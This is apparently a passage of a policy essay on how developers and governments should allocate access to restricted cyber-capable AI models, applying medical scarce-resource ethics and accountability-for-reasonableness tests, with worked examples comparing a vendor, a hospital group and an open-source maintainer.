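For decades, doctors have had to choose who gets scarce treatment, and they have tried most of the obvious principles for choosing. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) assesses eight of them. It calls some insufficient, because each leaves out something important but can be part of a good system. It rejects others as flawed, because they let irrelevant facts decide who gets treated. The right-hand column below shows one way to apply the principles to a restricted model.

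| Principle | Verdict of Persad and colleagues | Equivalent for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | A draw among qualified applicants |
| First come, first served | Reject | A waiting list |
| Sickest first | Reject | Whoever is in most danger now |
| Youngest first | Include | None |
| Save the most lives | Include | Prevent the most losses |
| Best prognosis | Include | Whoever can carry out the repairs |
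| Usefulness to others | Include in some emergencies | Vendors and maintainers whose patches protect other people |
| Reward for past sacrifice | Include only for irreplaceable people with serious losses | Perhaps a few long-serving volunteer maintainers |

First come, first served favors people who hear about a treatment early and have the time and money to get to it, even though it looks neutral. A bank with a compliance department can apply for a new program on the day it opens, while a hospital may not hear about it for months. Persad and colleagues also object that well-off patients join several transplant waiting lists at once, much as JPMorganChase belongs to four of the schemes for flaws found by AI. They don't consider ability to pay a plausible way to allocate life-saving treatment.

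They object to treating the sickest first because it ignores people who are healthier now but will be just as sick later, when there may be nothing left for them. They grant that the rule makes more sense when the scarcity is temporary. Hearts for transplant are always scarce, but Mythos Preview was scarce for only about four months before anyone could download a rough equivalent. Helping those in most danger first is therefore more reasonable for a restricted model than for a heart, as long as the others can safely wait their turn.

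An invented example shows how the principles conflict. A program has one place and three applicants: a software vendor with 5 million users, a hospital group with 200,000 patients, and a volunteer who maintains an open-source library that 1 million people rely on. Whichever applicant gets access, each person who depends on it becomes less likely to suffer a loss in the coming year.

| Applicant | People | Risk without access | Risk with access | Losses averted | Tokens needed | Losses averted per billion tokens |
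|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vendor | 5,000,000 | 2% | 1.5% | 25,000 | 10 billion | 2,500 |
| Hospital group | 200,000 | 10% | 4% | 12,000 | 10 billion | 1,200 |
| Maintainer | 1,000,000 | 3% | 1% | 20,000 | 1 billion | 20,000 |

The vendor prevents the most losses. The hospital's patients are the worst off because they face the highest risk without help, and each of them also gains the most from help. The maintainer does the most good per token.

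The choice depends partly on whether user places or computing power is scarce. If the developer limits the number of users because each one might leak the model, it doesn't matter that the maintainer needs few tokens, and the choice is between the vendor and the hospital. If computing power is scarce and places aren't, the maintainer should come first. If 10 billion tokens were available, the maintainer would use one billion and leave nine billion for the vendor. Assuming the vendor's results are proportional to its tokens, the two together would prevent 42,500 losses, compared with 25,000 if the vendor used all 10 billion.

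The table also counts every loss equally, although a canceled operation is worse than a stolen password. The hospital group overtakes the vendor if each of its losses counts for more than about 2.1 times as much (25,000 ÷ 12,000). This threshold is the same whether the extra weight reflects the severity of the loss or priority for people in greater danger. Many people would accept a factor of two for patients, so the vendor's lead is fragile.

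The most important correction is to subtract what each applicant could achieve without a place. Suppose that the vendor, which has skilled engineers, could prevent 60% of its 25,000 losses with a model on general sale, while the hospital could prevent 25% of its losses and the maintainer 20%. The restricted model would then prevent a further 10,000 losses at the vendor, 9,000 at the hospital and 16,000 at the maintainer, so the maintainer ranks first even on total benefit. A developer that ranks applicants by how many people they protect, as Anthropic seems to have done with its first partners, will tend to overrate those who need the restricted model least.

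Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough and a fair system must combine several. For a restricted model, a sensible combination would first exclude applicants who can't keep the model secure or act on what it finds. It would then rank the rest by the additional losses they could prevent, counting the worst losses more heavily, and draw lots between applicants whose estimates are nearly equal. The lottery would give unknown organizations a chance when the estimates are too rough to separate them from famous ones. The hospital might well fail the first test, and its patients would then need protection in another way, such as through a security firm.

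### Making the decision

People who disagree about these weights can still agree on how to decide. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes between whether a decision is right and whether it is legitimate, meaning that someone with the proper authority made it in a proper way. We can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate even if we think the jury got it wrong.

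In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed accountability for reasonableness, a test of legitimacy for health insurers. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* (Dupras, Dubé and colleagues, 2024) explains its four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, and those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People affected by a decision must be able to challenge it and get it revised. Finally, someone must make sure that the other three conditions are met.

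| Condition | Project Glasswing | Application programs of Anthropic and OpenAI | US trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | General aims published, most members unnamed | Tiers and eligibility published | Criteria unpublished, technical threshold classified |
| Relevant reasons | Largely, since partners' software protects many people | Largely, since the checks concern identity, security and use | Impossible to tell |
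| Appeal | No outside body | No outside body | No right enforceable in court |
| Enforcement | By Anthropic itself | By each company itself | By the government itself |

The application programs are clearly better than Glasswing on the first condition, because a rejected applicant can at least compare itself with published requirements. None of the programs does well on the last two.

Relevance is the hardest condition to apply. *The ethical canary*, a paper on setting priorities in healthcare, reports that critics find it unclear which reasons count as relevant. How much an applicant spends with the developer is surely irrelevant to whether it should get a dangerous model. Nationality is harder to judge, because an American official may think Chinese ownership is obviously relevant while engineers at an excluded company think it obviously isn't, and both could be fair-minded.

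Secrecy is sometimes justified, but only if it is narrow. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts the American threshold, which outsiders can't see, with the EU's power to examine models, which is based on published law. The NSA may have good reasons to hide the tests it runs on a model, since publishing them could teach attackers what to look for. Those reasons don't justify hiding what a hospital must do to become a trusted partner. Such requirements can be published without revealing the tests, just as driving examiners publish what their test covers but not the questions.

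An appeal also has to be quick. If a head start lasts four months, a hospital that wins its appeal after six months has missed it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so different reviewers should be able to decide an appeal within two weeks. Applicants could use a lower tier while they waited.

Someone outside the program then has to check that the reasons are real. Dupras and colleagues studied a similar problem in genetics, where researchers often leave data from minority groups out of their analyses. Of the 58 studies they examined, 45 had done so, and 31 of those gave no justification. They would leave enforcement to funders, ethics boards and journals, whose approval researchers already need. Governments, which are among AI developers' largest customers, could similarly refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't explain why it rejects applicants.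 The external auditors that developers promised to hire by the end of December could also compare a sample of rejected applications with the published criteria, although the accord doesn't seem to require it.

Persad and colleagues point out that a good procedure can't guarantee a just result. A panel could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still choose the vendor over the hospital each time.

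### Whether restriction favors large companies

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, argues that tiered access usually leaves out small organizations, whether a company or a regulator decides who gets access. The early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber were mostly large, well-known companies, and many had access to both. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and lobbyists who help win approval. If approval matters more than the quality of a product, smaller competitors have to divert money from research to winning favor.

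Others worry more about power than about markets. UN Today objected that a private company had chosen who got Mythos Preview with no government mandate or international oversight. Government involvement since June hasn't removed the worry because, as the Stimson Center notes, officials can use the same controls to punish a company they dislike. RUSI adds that developers now negotiate separately with Washington, which makes each one easier to pressure. A published standard for the whole industry would help developers resist that pressure.

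The R Street Institute also claims that restriction doesn't keep the capability from attackers. It cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells help with repairing flaws. All eight models tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had made famous, including a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, while Mythos had to search an entire operating system, and that search is most of the work. The claim also weakens the institute's own complaint, because excluded defenders can use cheap open models and have lost little if those models are just as good. If the open models are worse, restriction does keep something from attackers.

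The best reply to these critics is that an immediate public release would hurt many of the same outsiders more. In the earlier example, the outsider with custom software finished its repairs in month 16, so it was exposed for 10 months after the six-month head start ended. With an immediate public release, it would be exposed for all 16 months unless the model sped up its repairs, and it would be better off only if it finished before month 10. The bank in the R Street Institute's own example, which scans its source code continuously, might manage that, but a hospital with two IT staff wouldn't, because it would still lack the people to do the repairs.

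A small software company with good engineers is a harder case for defenders of restriction. Suppose it would finish in month 12 without the model and in month 5 with it.

| Arrangement | Head start | Company finishes in | Exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted, company excluded | 6 months | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Public release | None | Month 5 | 5 months |
| Restricted, company approved | 6 months | Month 5 | None |

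A small, competent company has good reason to prefer public release to being excluded, but being approved for access is better for it than either, as long as admitting such companies doesn't much shorten the head start that restriction provides. The critics are therefore right that the lists have favored large companies unnecessarily, but wrong to conclude that developers should release the newest model to everyone. Developers can instead admit many more small, competent organizations.

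The reply also doesn't justify choosing incumbents for the available places. In a pandemic, workers who make vaccine may get it early because they protect other people, and Persad and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the workers' lives count for more. A large vendor's claim to a restricted model also rests on protecting others, so the vendor should have to release its fixes to everyone who uses the software, and lose its priority if it doesn't. This argument doesn't support early access to a general-purpose product such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

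Restriction can also hurt outsiders by using up money and attention. According to the Stimson Center, while officials worked on access to models, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency it had asked to help rural hospitals. Nobody has shown that the work on access caused the proposed cut. But a government that restricts access on the hospital's behalf and also cuts the help the hospital would get in return fails Hansson's test.

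How far to widen access depends on several facts that people could collect. The most useful is how many months of repair time the model saves organizations of different sizes. If small organizations save more time than the head start they would give up, the case for public release becomes much stronger. Evaluators could also measure how much more damage an attacker could do with the restricted model than with the best open-weight one. If the difference is very small, there is hardly any reason to exclude anyone.

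Testing the charge of favoritism requires different evidence. Developers know how many qualified small and large applicants they refuse, and could publish the figures by size, sector and country. Those figures would miss organizations that never applied, so someone would also have to survey them. Competition authorities could check whether organizations that get access to a model then win customers from excluded rivals. If they do, and their software is no safer for its users than their rivals', the program has mainly given them a commercial advantage.
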